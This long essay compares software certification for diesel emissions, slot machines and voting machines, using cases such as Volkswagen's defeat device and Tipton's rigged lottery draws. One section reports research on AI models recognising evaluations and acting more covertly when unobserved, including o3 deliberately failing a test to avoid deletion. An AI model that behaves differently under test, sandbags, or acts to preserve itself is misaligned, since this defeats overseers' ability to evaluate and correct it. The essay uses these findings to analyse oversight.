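Diesel cars in Europe were emitting more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs, on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the road tests because it hoped to show European legislators that cars built for the stricter American limits stayed clean. It was not looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. They had planned to drive around West Virginia and northern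 Florida but moved to southern California to find suitable cars, which brought CARB's test laboratory within reach. Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, said that serendipity had played a major role.

The team tested three cars between March and May 2013: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies as an X5. Each carried a portable analyser, the Horiba OBS-2200, which measured the gases in the exhaust as the car drove. There were five routes, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road, and the Passat also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these NOx results:

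| Car | How it removes NOx | On the five routes | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | A trap that stores NOx and must be cleaned regularly | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | A urea solution injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | About a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | A urea solution injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

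The study ruled out several innocent explanations. The team scanned the cars for fault codes and found none. It ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments on the Passat to check its readings. Cold engines normally emit more NOx than warm ones, so the cars should have emitted less on the road, where their engines were warm, than in the first part of the laboratory test, which began with a cold engine. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in most kinds of driving.

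Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy but did not identify its cause or draw any conclusion about cheating. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, suggested a technical reason for some of the Jetta's excess emissions, and warned against generalising from three cars. The Passat even met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on.

### From the discrepancy to the admission

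The university team presented its data in March 2014 and delivered the final report in May. CARB, working with the EPA, then ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the plea agreement, Volkswagen engineers formed a task force, and their supervisors decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference.

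Volkswagen also offered a software update as a repair in about 2014. It told regulators that the update would improve the cars, but not that it also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably. An authority that accepts a software fix without examining it may be approving a change that makes the fault harder to detect.

Regulators made progress when they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that kept the defeat device secret. An employee ignored instructions at the meeting and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean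 Air Act violations*, Volkswagen disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second set of settings meant to run only during certification tests.

The road tests caught the fraud, but the agencies got an explanation only because they had power over certification and one employee disobeyed instructions. The university could measure exhaust while its funding lasted, but it could not have made Volkswagen answer questions. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

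### How the software recognised a test

A defeat device needs a part that detects whether a test is under way and a part that changes the car's behaviour. The detection can be crude. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs designed to treat the air conditioning being on as a sign that no test was under way, because testers left it off. A defeat device can occasionally misclassify ordinary driving as a test with little harm to the manufacturer, but it must never miss a test.

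Volkswagen's version was far more elaborate. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study by Contag, Li and other computer scientists in Germany and California, reconstructed it from the software of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. The software's documentation calls the deciding function the "customer-specific acoustic condition" (the customer was Volkswagen). The name suggests a way of making the engine quieter.

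In the versions they describe in most detail, the function worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost any normal start met these conditions. The software then assumed that a test was under way.
2. As the car drove, the software kept track of the time and the distance covered. It compared them with stored profiles, each made of two curves that gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test.
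3. If the car strayed outside a profile, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to road mode.

A driver who goes straight onto a motorway and keeps to 100 km/h covers nearly 17 km in ten minutes, almost as far as a car on the main American test travels in 31 minutes. That trip soon leaves the band around the test, but a slow drive through town might stay inside one for much longer.

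The number of profiles grew from none in documents of 2005 and 2006 to five in 2007, seven in early 2009 and eventually ten. Some later profiles were so loose that one fitted ten different official tests. To distinguish tests from real driving, the software also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees from the centre, since nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer.

The program stored the result in a single variable, 1 for a test and 0 for the road, which other parts of the program used to choose their settings. One setting controlled how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more gas reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles, when the law required 120,000. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, road mode used less urea solution,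 so the cars could have a smaller urea tank and a bigger boot.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system, so they made cars start in road mode and added the steering check. Two supervisors who heard the engineers' explanation told them to destroy the document that illustrated it.

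### Finding the device in the firmware

Contag and colleagues worked without Volkswagen's help. They downloaded official firmware from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and got more from the online forums of car tuners, enthusiasts who modify their engines. They also found leaked "function sheets" on the forums, in which Bosch, the maker of the control unit, documents each part of the software with diagrams. They could not be certain that the sheets were authentic, but checked that important parts, including the acoustic condition, matched the firmware.

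The researchers first worked out by hand how the defeat device operated, then wrote a static analysis tool called CurveDiff to look for it in other versions of the firmware. The tool translates the firmware into a form that lets it trace each value from where it is computed to where it is used. It then searches for calls to a routine that reads a value off a stored curve. Engine software calls this routine often, so the tool keeps only pairs of calls that take the same time value, read two different curves, and feed into one check of whether a distance lies between the two resulting values. Finally, it compares each pair of curves with the published emissions tests.

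The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware files and finished analysing 924. The tool flagged 406 of these as containing a Volkswagen-style device, and in 333 of them at least one profile was active. The average file took less than two minutes. In 247 files, the tool also confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the exhaust recirculation settings, so for those files there is evidence that the software both recognised a test and changed the emission controls.

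CurveDiff would not have found the other device in the study, which was in the Fiat 500X. That car used the same family of control unit but had no acoustic condition or profiles. The team read its function sheet and firmware by hand and found two sets of rules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, the trap was cleaned less often and emissions rose.

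Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared. The statement may have been literally true, because a timer does not detect anything. But the American definition of a defeat device, which European law follows closely, depends on how the device affects emissions in normal driving, not on whether it recognises a test.

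The method has other gaps. CurveDiff examines each function of the program separately, so it could miss a check spread across several. A manufacturer could also write software that compares speed or engine load, rather than distance, with the values expected in a test, or could cheat without software by over-inflating the tyres for the dynamometer. The researchers built the tool after learning what the device looked like, so its speed is weak evidence of how long a first discovery would take.

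### Would a regulator reading the code have noticed?

There is a good case that a code review would have exposed the cheat. Kirill Levchenko, who led the Californian half of the team, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view." An engine has no obvious acoustic reason to compare its journey with seven distance curves, and anyone who plotted the curves next to the official tests would have seen the match. Fiat's labels were even plainer. Insiders also easily recognised the function's purpose. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" cycle-beating, the industry's term for cheating a test, and could not be used as it was in the American cars.

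One reason to doubt that code review would have caught the function is the amount of material. The diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of a Bosch function sheet that runs to 8,771 pages, and Fiat's function sheet has 12,547. Barr's team needed about 18 months to review Toyota's engine software, and a regulator would have to review new versions from many manufacturers every year. The function was also hard to recognise, because it had a harmless name and most of the sensors involved have legitimate uses. In 2006, before it contained any profiles, it would have looked even less suspicious. A company that expected regulators to read its code would also have hidden the function better.

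The source code might not have settled the matter either. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that the car manufacturers enabled them by filling in values, such as the points on the curves. In 73 of the 406 flagged files, the values left every profile switched off. A reviewer with Bosch's source code but not Volkswagen's values would have found a device that could recognise tests, but no proof that any car used it.

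A general reading of the code would probably have missed the device, but a narrower one could well have caught it. A reviewer could have started from the commands that control exhaust recirculation, traced everything that influenced them, and compared the result with the list of devices in Volkswagen's application. The acoustic condition would have been missing from that list. The best time to do this was the spring of 2014, when the road tests had shown which cars to examine and which pollutant to follow. CARB instead spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, while Volkswagen was offering official firmware to repair shops online.

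### What regulators changed

The EPA and CARB changed their tests first. On 25 September 2015, a week after the scandal became public, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB told all manufacturers the same day that it would start such tests immediately.

The 3.0-litre engines show how much difference the new tests made. In January 2015 CARB had refused to certify the 2016 models until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not share the smaller engines' problem. Audi's representatives gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The new tests produced evidence against these cars in less than six weeks. CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen on 2 November that its applications had "neither described nor justified" a defeat device in these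 engines. Volkswagen denied the charge that day. On 19 November Audi admitted to three undisclosed devices and conceded that one was a defeat device.

Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with road measurements, a wider range of temperatures and altitudes, and "surprise" test cycles that authorities would change from time to time. A surprise cycle is somewhat less fair than a published one, because two manufacturers may face tests of different difficulty. Authorities can limit the unfairness by keeping the published test for certification and using the surprise test to look for large discrepancies.

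Almost a year before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process (ICCT 2014). They became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. A road test is much harder for a car's software to recognise than a laboratory test, but its rules still limit the temperature and length of the trip, and a manufacturer could design for those limits. In 2016 the EU also began requiring manufacturers to disclose strategies that alter the emission controls, as the United States had long done. Since September 2020, EU approval authorities have had the right to access the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work.

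These European rules are still the basis of approval in late 2026. Their successor, Euro 7, keeps the road test and is due to apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. American law still bans defeat devices and relies on manufacturers to list their auxiliary devices. The laboratory test remains central to American certification.

### AI models that recognise tests

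Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem, which they call evaluation awareness. A model can often detect that it is being tested, and this may change how it behaves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

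Recognising a test does harm only if it changes behaviour, just as the acoustic condition did nothing until other parts of the program used it. The best evidence that this happens in AI models comes from a 2025 project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers edited the written reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model produces before it acts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

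This is the nearest equivalent to driving the same car in the laboratory and on the road, though the gap is much smaller than Volkswagen's. The model still acted covertly in many runs where its reasoning mentioned a test, and did not act covertly in most runs where such remarks had been removed. In a related experiment on Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

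Another often-cited result fits the comparison less well. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The model was responding to a threat in the test material, so the result is evidence that a model can hide an ability, but not that it does so whenever it recognises a test.

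Reading a model's written reasoning also undercounts evaluation awareness. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it in 0.8% of cases by reading what the model wrote, and in 6.5% by examining its internal activity. The methods for reading that activity are imperfect, so the second figure may include false alarms. Apollo Research, whose own work would benefit from deeper access, uses such numbers to argue that outside evaluators need it. But the editing experiment alone shows that inputs and outputs are not enough to measure the effect.

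Some lessons from Volkswagen apply directly to AI models. A fixed, well-known test is easy to recognise, so evaluators should vary their tests and make them resemble real work. They should also keep the tests secret from the developer, and the European Commission can use its power to have logging switched off for this purpose. Above all, comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use can expose a problem before anyone knows its cause. For a model, this means checking records of real use, while protecting users' privacy, as well as running more realistic tests.

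Volkswagen's case differs from that of AI models in how the behaviour came about. Volkswagen's employees designed the acoustic condition's profiles to match the tests, argued about the device in meetings and left emails. Apollo Research describes evaluation awareness as a side effect of training models to reason about their circumstances, an ability that is useful in ordinary work. A developer could therefore state truthfully that it had installed no device for recognising tests. No employee could reveal one, and a reviewer who searched the source code would not find one. Unless the developer has looked for the behaviour, it may know as little about it as the regulator does.

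Harmful behaviour by an AI model is also harder to measure in use than excess emissions. A car emits NOx on every trip, so the Jetta's excess was obvious after a few drives, but a model might do something seriously harmful once in 100,000 conversations, and a small sample of real use could easily miss it. There is also no numerical legal limit to compare the model's behaviour with, as there is for NOx.

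Removing the behaviour is also a different problem in an AI model. Volkswagen's engineers could have deleted the profiles and checked that they were gone. If a developer trains a model not to mention that it is being tested, the model may still recognise tests without saying so, and evaluators would lose one of their few warnings. Apollo Research raises the same concern about safety training in general, which can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause.

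The American rule on defeat devices partly avoids the problem of missing intent, because it covers any "element of design" that makes emission controls less effective in normal use, whatever its purpose. Evaluation awareness is hardly an element of design, so the wording would have to change. But a rule for AI models could also be based on effect, requiring developers to measure and report how much a model's behaviour under test differs from its behaviour in use. If a developer had deliberately trained its model to recognise the regulator's tests, investigators could look for evidence in internal messages and instructions, as in the Volkswagen case, and also in the training data.

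## Certifying through testing laboratories: slot machines and lottery computers

Slot machine makers hand over their source code, usually to a private testing laboratory, before they sell any machines, whereas Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years without showing regulators the code that ran their engines. Slot machine makers do this because the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) prohibits selling a gambling machine in Nevada until the state has approved it, except for use in an authorised trial.

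Makers also risk less by submitting their code than trading firms thought they would under the CFTC's draft rule. The laboratory must keep the code confidential, and every competitor must submit the same material. Players cannot check a machine's odds, so official approval makes the product easier to trust.

### From the maker to the laboratory

A licensed maker that wants to sell a simple three-reel slot machine in Nevada starts by hiring a testing laboratory that the state has registered. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) is a private company that tests gambling equipment, and many regulators use its standards as a starting point for their own. The current version of GLI-11, its standard for slot machines, dates from 2016. Nevada has its own technical standards and must approve the laboratory's test methods, but the work is much the same as under GLI-11.

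Under GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020), the maker's submission includes all the source code, the finished program, the tools needed to compile the code, and the calculations behind the payouts. Each module should carry a note of who changed it, when and why. The code must be complete enough to compile, so the laboratory would soon notice a missing file.

The laboratory can compile the source code itself and compare hashes of the result with hashes of the maker's program. Matching hashes show that the program that will run was built from the code the laboratory reads. Alternatively, the laboratory can watch the maker compile the program. Nevada requires the laboratory to attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the version it tested. This wording allows harmless differences, such as a date that the compiler inserts.

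Nevada also asks for a hash of each installed file, normally made with a method called SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2017 that they could construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest maker could in principle prepare a harmless program and a rigged one with the same hash. Newer methods such as SHA-256, which GLI also uses, do not have this known weakness.

A reviewer at the laboratory reads the code. GLI's *Standards for Gaming Devices* (2016), the text of GLI-11, requires a review of every algorithm critical to the random outcome. The reviewer looks for bias, programming errors, malicious code and undisclosed switches. This is a much narrower job than Barr's team had with Toyota's engine software, because the reviewer knows which function matters and what it should do.

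### Calculating the payout

A Nevada machine must in theory pay back at least 75% of the money bet, for every wager that a player can choose. If each of the three reels has 20 equally likely positions, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible results. The maker might submit the following calculation for a bet of one credit:

| Result | Matching positions on each reel | Ways to get it | Credits paid each time | Credits paid in total |
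|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three bells | 3 | 27 | 60 | 1,620 |
| Three cherries | 6 | 216 | 20 | 4,320 |
| Anything else | – | 7,756 | 0 | 0 |
| **All results** | | **8,000** | | **6,940** |

If every result came up once, players would bet 8,000 credits and get back 6,940, or 86.75%. If the maker replaced the seven on the third reel with a blank, the jackpot would become impossible, the payout would fall to 5,940 ÷ 8,000, or 74.25%, and the machine would break the rule.

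A tester who only played the machine might not notice, because even the honest version has about a 29% chance of paying no jackpot in 10,000 games. The laboratory therefore checks the calculation and confirms that the program uses the same reels and prizes as the calculation.

### Testing the random numbers

The calculation assumes that all 20 positions on a reel are equally likely. A program called a random number generator chooses the position. Most generators start from a number called a seed and use a formula to produce a long sequence that only looks random.

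A small mistake in using these numbers can change the odds. Suppose the generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the programmer converts each one to a reel position by dividing by 20 and keeping the remainder. Because 256 is not a multiple of 20, positions 0 to 15 each come up for 13 of the 256 numbers, but positions 16 to 19 each come up for only 12. If the seven is at position 19 on all three reels, the jackpot comes up once in about 9,700 games instead of once in 8,000. GLI-11 requires this conversion to be entirely free of bias. The programmer could fix it by discarding any number above 239 and drawing again.

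The laboratory also runs statistical tests on the output. GLI gives the example of collecting 51 million draws from a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49. Each number should appear about 5.2 million times, give or take a few thousand. A number that came up only 0.2% too often would appear some 10,000 extra times, enough to stand out. Other tests look for links between one draw and the next. GLI-11 sets a 99% confidence level for the tests as a whole, so a sound generator would fail about once in 100 attempts.

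These tests show whether numbers are evenly spread and free of obvious patterns, but not whether somebody could predict them. The digits of pi look random in such tests, yet anyone who recognises them can work out the next one. Testing the output also can't reveal a generator that behaves differently on days when nobody is testing it, which only reading the code is likely to uncover.

### Approval, fees and later changes

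Once the maker has the laboratory's certification, it applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state agency that inspects machines. The Board charges $200 an hour and requires a deposit of at least $13,000 for a new machine, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The minimum deposit would cover 65 hours. The maker also pays the laboratory a fee that the two agree on.

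The Board can demand up to two machines, take them apart and destroy components. It can also order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino. But under 2024 guidelines, it relies on the laboratory's results "to the fullest extent possible", according to Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*.

Before approval, the Board's staff write an explanation of how the machine works and send it to the maker. The maker must correct any mistakes and certify under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the explanation is accurate. Someone who had hidden a function would have to sign a false statement. The laboratory also signs its certification under penalty of perjury.

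Any change to the software that determines wins and losses needs new approval. Changes to graphics and sound that do not affect play are exempt. The maker describes the change and names the affected modules, but GLI asks for the source code of the whole program so that it can look for changes the maker did not mention. Nevada requires the laboratory to report any it finds. In an emergency, the Board's chair can approve a repair orally, and the maker then has 15 days to apply in writing.

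Online gambling companies update their software more often, so the Board has relaxed the procedure for them. They can install some minor updates as soon as they have notified the Board, and then have 180 days to submit the laboratory's certification. AI companies would probably ask for something similar, since they often change their models and the software around them. But the Board can list changes to a slot machine that do not affect the odds, while a developer who retrains a model cannot be nearly as sure which behaviour will stay the same.

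### Machines that insiders altered

Certification covers one version of a program, and several of the best-known frauds involved versions that had not been certified. In 1989 Nevada regulators found that American Coin, which ran video poker machines around Las Vegas, had altered program chips to withhold top jackpots. The company paid a $1 million fine and lost its licence. The players' losses are hard to estimate because players could not tell when a jackpot had been withheld. Nevada had a procedure for approving software but had not made sure that the machines ran the approved version.

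Ron Harris looked for flaws in gambling software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. In the early 1990s he used his access to rig some slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. He and his accomplices took thousands of dollars this way.

Harris then wrote a program that predicted the results of keno, a game in which players guess which numbers a machine will draw. In 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City. Staff became suspicious and called investigators, who traced the scheme to Harris. The regulator had given Harris the source code and the job of checking it, but had not supervised him closely enough. Replacing private laboratories with government engineers would not have prevented this fraud.

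### Eddie Tipton's lottery draws

Eddie Tipton had even more control over the machines he rigged. He was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa organisation that runs games for state lotteries. According to the Houston Press, he wrote the software for the random number generators that member states bought, built the computers, and often helped deliver and install them. The newspaper also found that he had stolen more than $1,700 in a break-in at 19. Nevada's rules would have barred a testing laboratory from hiring him to inspect gambling machines.

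The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how the scheme worked in that state's Megabucks game, in which players choose six numbers from 49. An altered file took over from the normal generator when three conditions were met:

- it was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year
- the draw took place after 8 p.m.
- it was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The program then computed its seeds from facts that Tipton knew, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. Anyone who knew the formula could work out a short list of possible results in advance. On all other days the machine drew numbers normally, so ordinary statistical tests would have found nothing wrong.

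In December 2007 Tipton gave his friend Robert Rhodes index cards with sets of numbers and told him to play them all. One set won a $2 million jackpot, which came to $783,257.72 as a lump sum after tax. Three years later Rhodes had second thoughts while buying tickets and played only some of the sets, leaving out one that won.

Authorities linked Tipton to six large prizes between 2005 and 2011, according to the ABA Journal. He agreed to repay $2.2 million, an amount later reduced to $1.65 million, according to GGB News' *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole*.

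An attempt to claim a prize, rather than an audit, exposed him. He had bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa himself, and officials there became suspicious when people tried to claim the prize without saying who had bought the ticket. Investigators released a shop's video of the buyer. Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught* reports that a Maine lottery employee recognised the voice as that of the man who had carried out a security audit in their offices. Iowa never paid the prize.

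Someone had erased or destroyed the computers that Tipton had worked on, so prosecutors had no digital evidence until they recovered Wisconsin's three generators, which the lottery had kept in locked storage since 2013. Experts recreated the conditions of the 2007 draw on the original machines and got the same six winning numbers. The CFTC had wanted trading firms to preserve old code for this kind of investigation.

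### Was the altered file there at certification?

Accounts of when Tipton installed the file differ. According to the ABA Journal, an Iowa investigator stated in an affidavit that Tipton installed it after a security firm had audited the machine. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* gives the same sequence, also from court documents.

Rhodes told investigators a different story, which he said he had heard from Tipton. In it, Tipton compiled the software in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and slipped in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, like a hash, but a simple one is easy to forge. If it just adds up the bytes, a programmer can adjust unused bytes until the total matches.

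The experts who examined the Wisconsin machines found that the altered file was not the one the association had submitted for outside verification. So the verifier did not read the rigged code and approve it, but it remains unclear whether Tipton switched the files during the verification or later.

The dates weakly suggest that the file arrived with the 2007 software update. Wisconsin received the machines in autumn 2004, and Tipton helped to update their software in late 2007, shortly before the first of four draws that the experts identified as rigged. If Megabucks already had the same draw nights, 23 November 2005 and 27 May 2006 also met the conditions, but neither is on the experts' list. However, the list also omits 23 November 2011, when the machines were still in service, so it may not cover every draw that met the conditions.

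Both accounts could also be true, but of different machines, since the prizes linked to Tipton go back to 2005. The Gazette reports that he admitted in court to tampering with generators so that others could claim jackpots in four states, but GGB News reports that he now says he is innocent. Rhodes's story deserves some caution because it is second-hand and comes from an accomplice who was cooperating with prosecutors. The investigator's version is better supported for the Wisconsin machines, but an earlier switch elsewhere remains possible.

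The two versions point to different remedies. If Tipton added the file after the audit, someone needed to keep comparing the installed software with the approved version. If he switched files while the auditor watched, the auditor should have compiled the program on a separate computer and compared cryptographic hashes. GLI's rules still allow a laboratory to watch the maker compile its program instead of compiling it itself. In either case, the lottery association should not have let the same man write the software and build, deliver and service the machines.

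### Faults in software that had passed

Other losses came from software that was running exactly as approved. In 2009 a gambler named John Kane found an error in Game King, a popular video poker machine. After winning at a low stake, he could go through a certain series of game and menu choices, raise the stake, and have the machine pay the old win again at the higher rate. He and a friend won hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos. Staff at the Silverton casino in Las Vegas became suspicious when a machine paid him seven jackpots in an hour and a half, the last two with the same cards.

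The error had been in approved software for about seven years. It appeared only when a casino had switched on an optional feature and a player made the right choices in the right order. Nobody had hidden it, and each part of the program seemed to work. GLI-11 now requires that no sequence of button presses produce a result contrary to the game's design, so such an error is a clear violation, but a tester still has to find it.

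A group based in Russia exploited a different weakness, in the random number generators of some older slot machines. Its members had worked out the formula that certain models used. A player filmed about two dozen spins with a phone, and colleagues used the results to calculate where the machine was in its sequence. They then signaled to the player when to press the button.

In 2014 a casino in Missouri noticed that several slot machines had paid out far more than they should, and found the player on its surveillance recordings. The numbers the machines generated were evenly spread, as the statistical tests required, but someone who knew the formula behind them could predict them. A team of four using this method could reportedly win more than $250,000 in a week.

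GLI-11 describes a remedy for this, a cryptographic generator that a skilled attacker cannot feasibly predict even with the source code, but regulators may choose whether to require it. Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, requires it for software-based generators in its *Gaming Device Control Programs*. Elsewhere, a laboratory may correctly certify a machine as meeting a standard that is too weak.

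### What laboratories catch, and who pays them

Scandals are a poor guide to how well laboratories work, because the faults they catch before a sale rarely make the news. Nevada collects better evidence by requiring each certification report to describe any issues found during testing, how they were resolved, and any change that the maker failed to declare. Totals from these reports would show how often laboratories find serious faults, and whether some find far fewer than others. Without these totals, one can judge laboratories only by their methods, which seem well suited to finding wrong payout calculations, biased generators and undeclared changes. They are much less suited to finding rare sequences of inputs or frauds by people who can alter a machine later.

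Until 2012, Nevada's own engineers did most of this testing. An article on the website of BMM, itself a testing laboratory, describes the plan to let makers choose and pay a private laboratory while state staff would "watch the watchdog". The industry hoped to use one set of tests for approval in several jurisdictions. Because makers choose the laboratory, one known for strict or slow work may lose customers to an easier one.

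Nevada tries to limit this danger. Laboratories and their staff may not own a stake in a gambling company or help to design its products. Inspectors who come from a maker may not test products they worked on there until they have been at the laboratory for a year. The Board can enter a laboratory at any time, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration. But laboratories may sell makers consulting services other than design advice, which gives them another reason to keep a customer happy.

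None of the frauds and errors described here clearly resulted from a laboratory being lenient with the company that paid it. Harris worked for the state, and Nevada's own engineers were responsible for approvals when the Game King error first went undetected. Payment by the maker could still do harm, since a laboratory that quietly skips a difficult test leaves little evidence.

The best evidence of harm from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from outside gambling. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their measurements rechecked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because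 the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

An AI developer that invites an evaluator on its own terms has even more influence over the evaluator than a slot maker has over its testing laboratory, because in most places the developer can release the model whatever the evaluator finds. A regulator could fund evaluations by charging developers a fee, but assign the evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The first evaluations would then be slower, because developers would have to work with evaluators who did not already know their systems.

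## Bringing in an independent second team: electronic voting

Like slot machines, American voting machines were tested by private laboratories that the makers chose and paid. The laboratories checked the machines and their source code against federal standards, and state election officials relied on the results. Almost nobody else could read the code. Between 2003 and 2007 independent researchers examined it, first because of a leak and then because state governments hired them. They found serious security flaws in systems that the laboratories had passed.

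### Diebold's leaked code

In 2003 an activist, Bev Harris, found the source code of Diebold's AccuVote-TS touch-screen voting machine on a public server. Diebold's voting systems were in use in 37 states. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, examined the 49,609 lines of code that ran on the machine itself. They did not have the code for the county computer that adds up the votes.

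A voter started the machine with a smartcard, a plastic card containing a chip. After the voter cast a vote, the machine sent the card a command to mark itself as cancelled. But the machine had no secure way to distinguish a genuine card from a homemade one, so a voter could vote repeatedly with a card programmed to ignore the command. Poll workers might notice more votes than voters, but they could not work out which votes to remove, because the machine kept a card's serial number only if the voter decided not to vote.

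The file that listed the candidates had no protection either. The machine recorded votes by a candidate's position in the list, so anyone who swapped two names in the file before the election would also swap those candidates' votes.

Diebold replied that the code was outdated and had never been used in an election, IT World Canada reported. The objection was fair, since the study examined a 2002 snapshot. Maryland and Ohio then hired three firms to examine newer versions, and Kohno and colleagues report that many of the same problems remained, including in machines that Maryland had just bought. One of the firms altered smartcards in a mock election and voted more than once.

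The laboratories had also left some of Diebold's code largely unexamined, including the part that handled small programs called AccuBasic scripts. California asked its own panel of experts to examine that part. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, explain that the laboratories had not thoroughly tested these scripts when they reviewed the rest of the code.

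### California's power to look again

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State and chief election officer, ordered a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of voting systems that the state had already approved. According to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), state law let her review a system at any time and make its maker pay. She did not need a court order or a suspicion of wrongdoing. Many makers had also agreed to such reviews when they applied for certification. If a maker refused, she could immediately start withdrawing approval of its system.

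Her office estimated the cost at $1.8 million, compared with about $450 million that California had spent or set aside for new voting equipment. Each system would cost about $262,000 to review, with the maker and a federal election fund each paying half. The makers therefore helped pay for this review too, but the state hired the University of California to choose the reviewers.

Bowen had to decide by 3 August 2007, because the law required six months' notice before the state withdrew an approval and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. The reviewers started in mid-June and had to finish by 20 July, which gave them about five weeks.

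### Readers, attackers and a documents team

The review covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each system, one team read the source code, a "red team" attacked the equipment, and another team studied the documents. A separate group tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines. In all, 42 researchers took part (Blaze, 2007, *California voting systems code review now released*). Matt Blaze led the eight-person team that read Sequoia's code, which had more than 800,000 lines.

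The code reviewers worked in a small windowless room at Berkeley with its own lock, an alarm, a safe for the disk drives and a network cut off from the outside. They spent their first week waiting for the code to arrive. The voting machines were in Sacramento with the red teams, so a reviewer who noticed a suspicious routine had to ask a red team to test it.

Combining the two methods made the findings more certain when there was enough time. The Hart code team worked out how an attacker could go from one polling-place device to the county's computer, and from there to every device in the county. The team tested some steps of this attack but had no time to try the whole sequence (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007, *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*).

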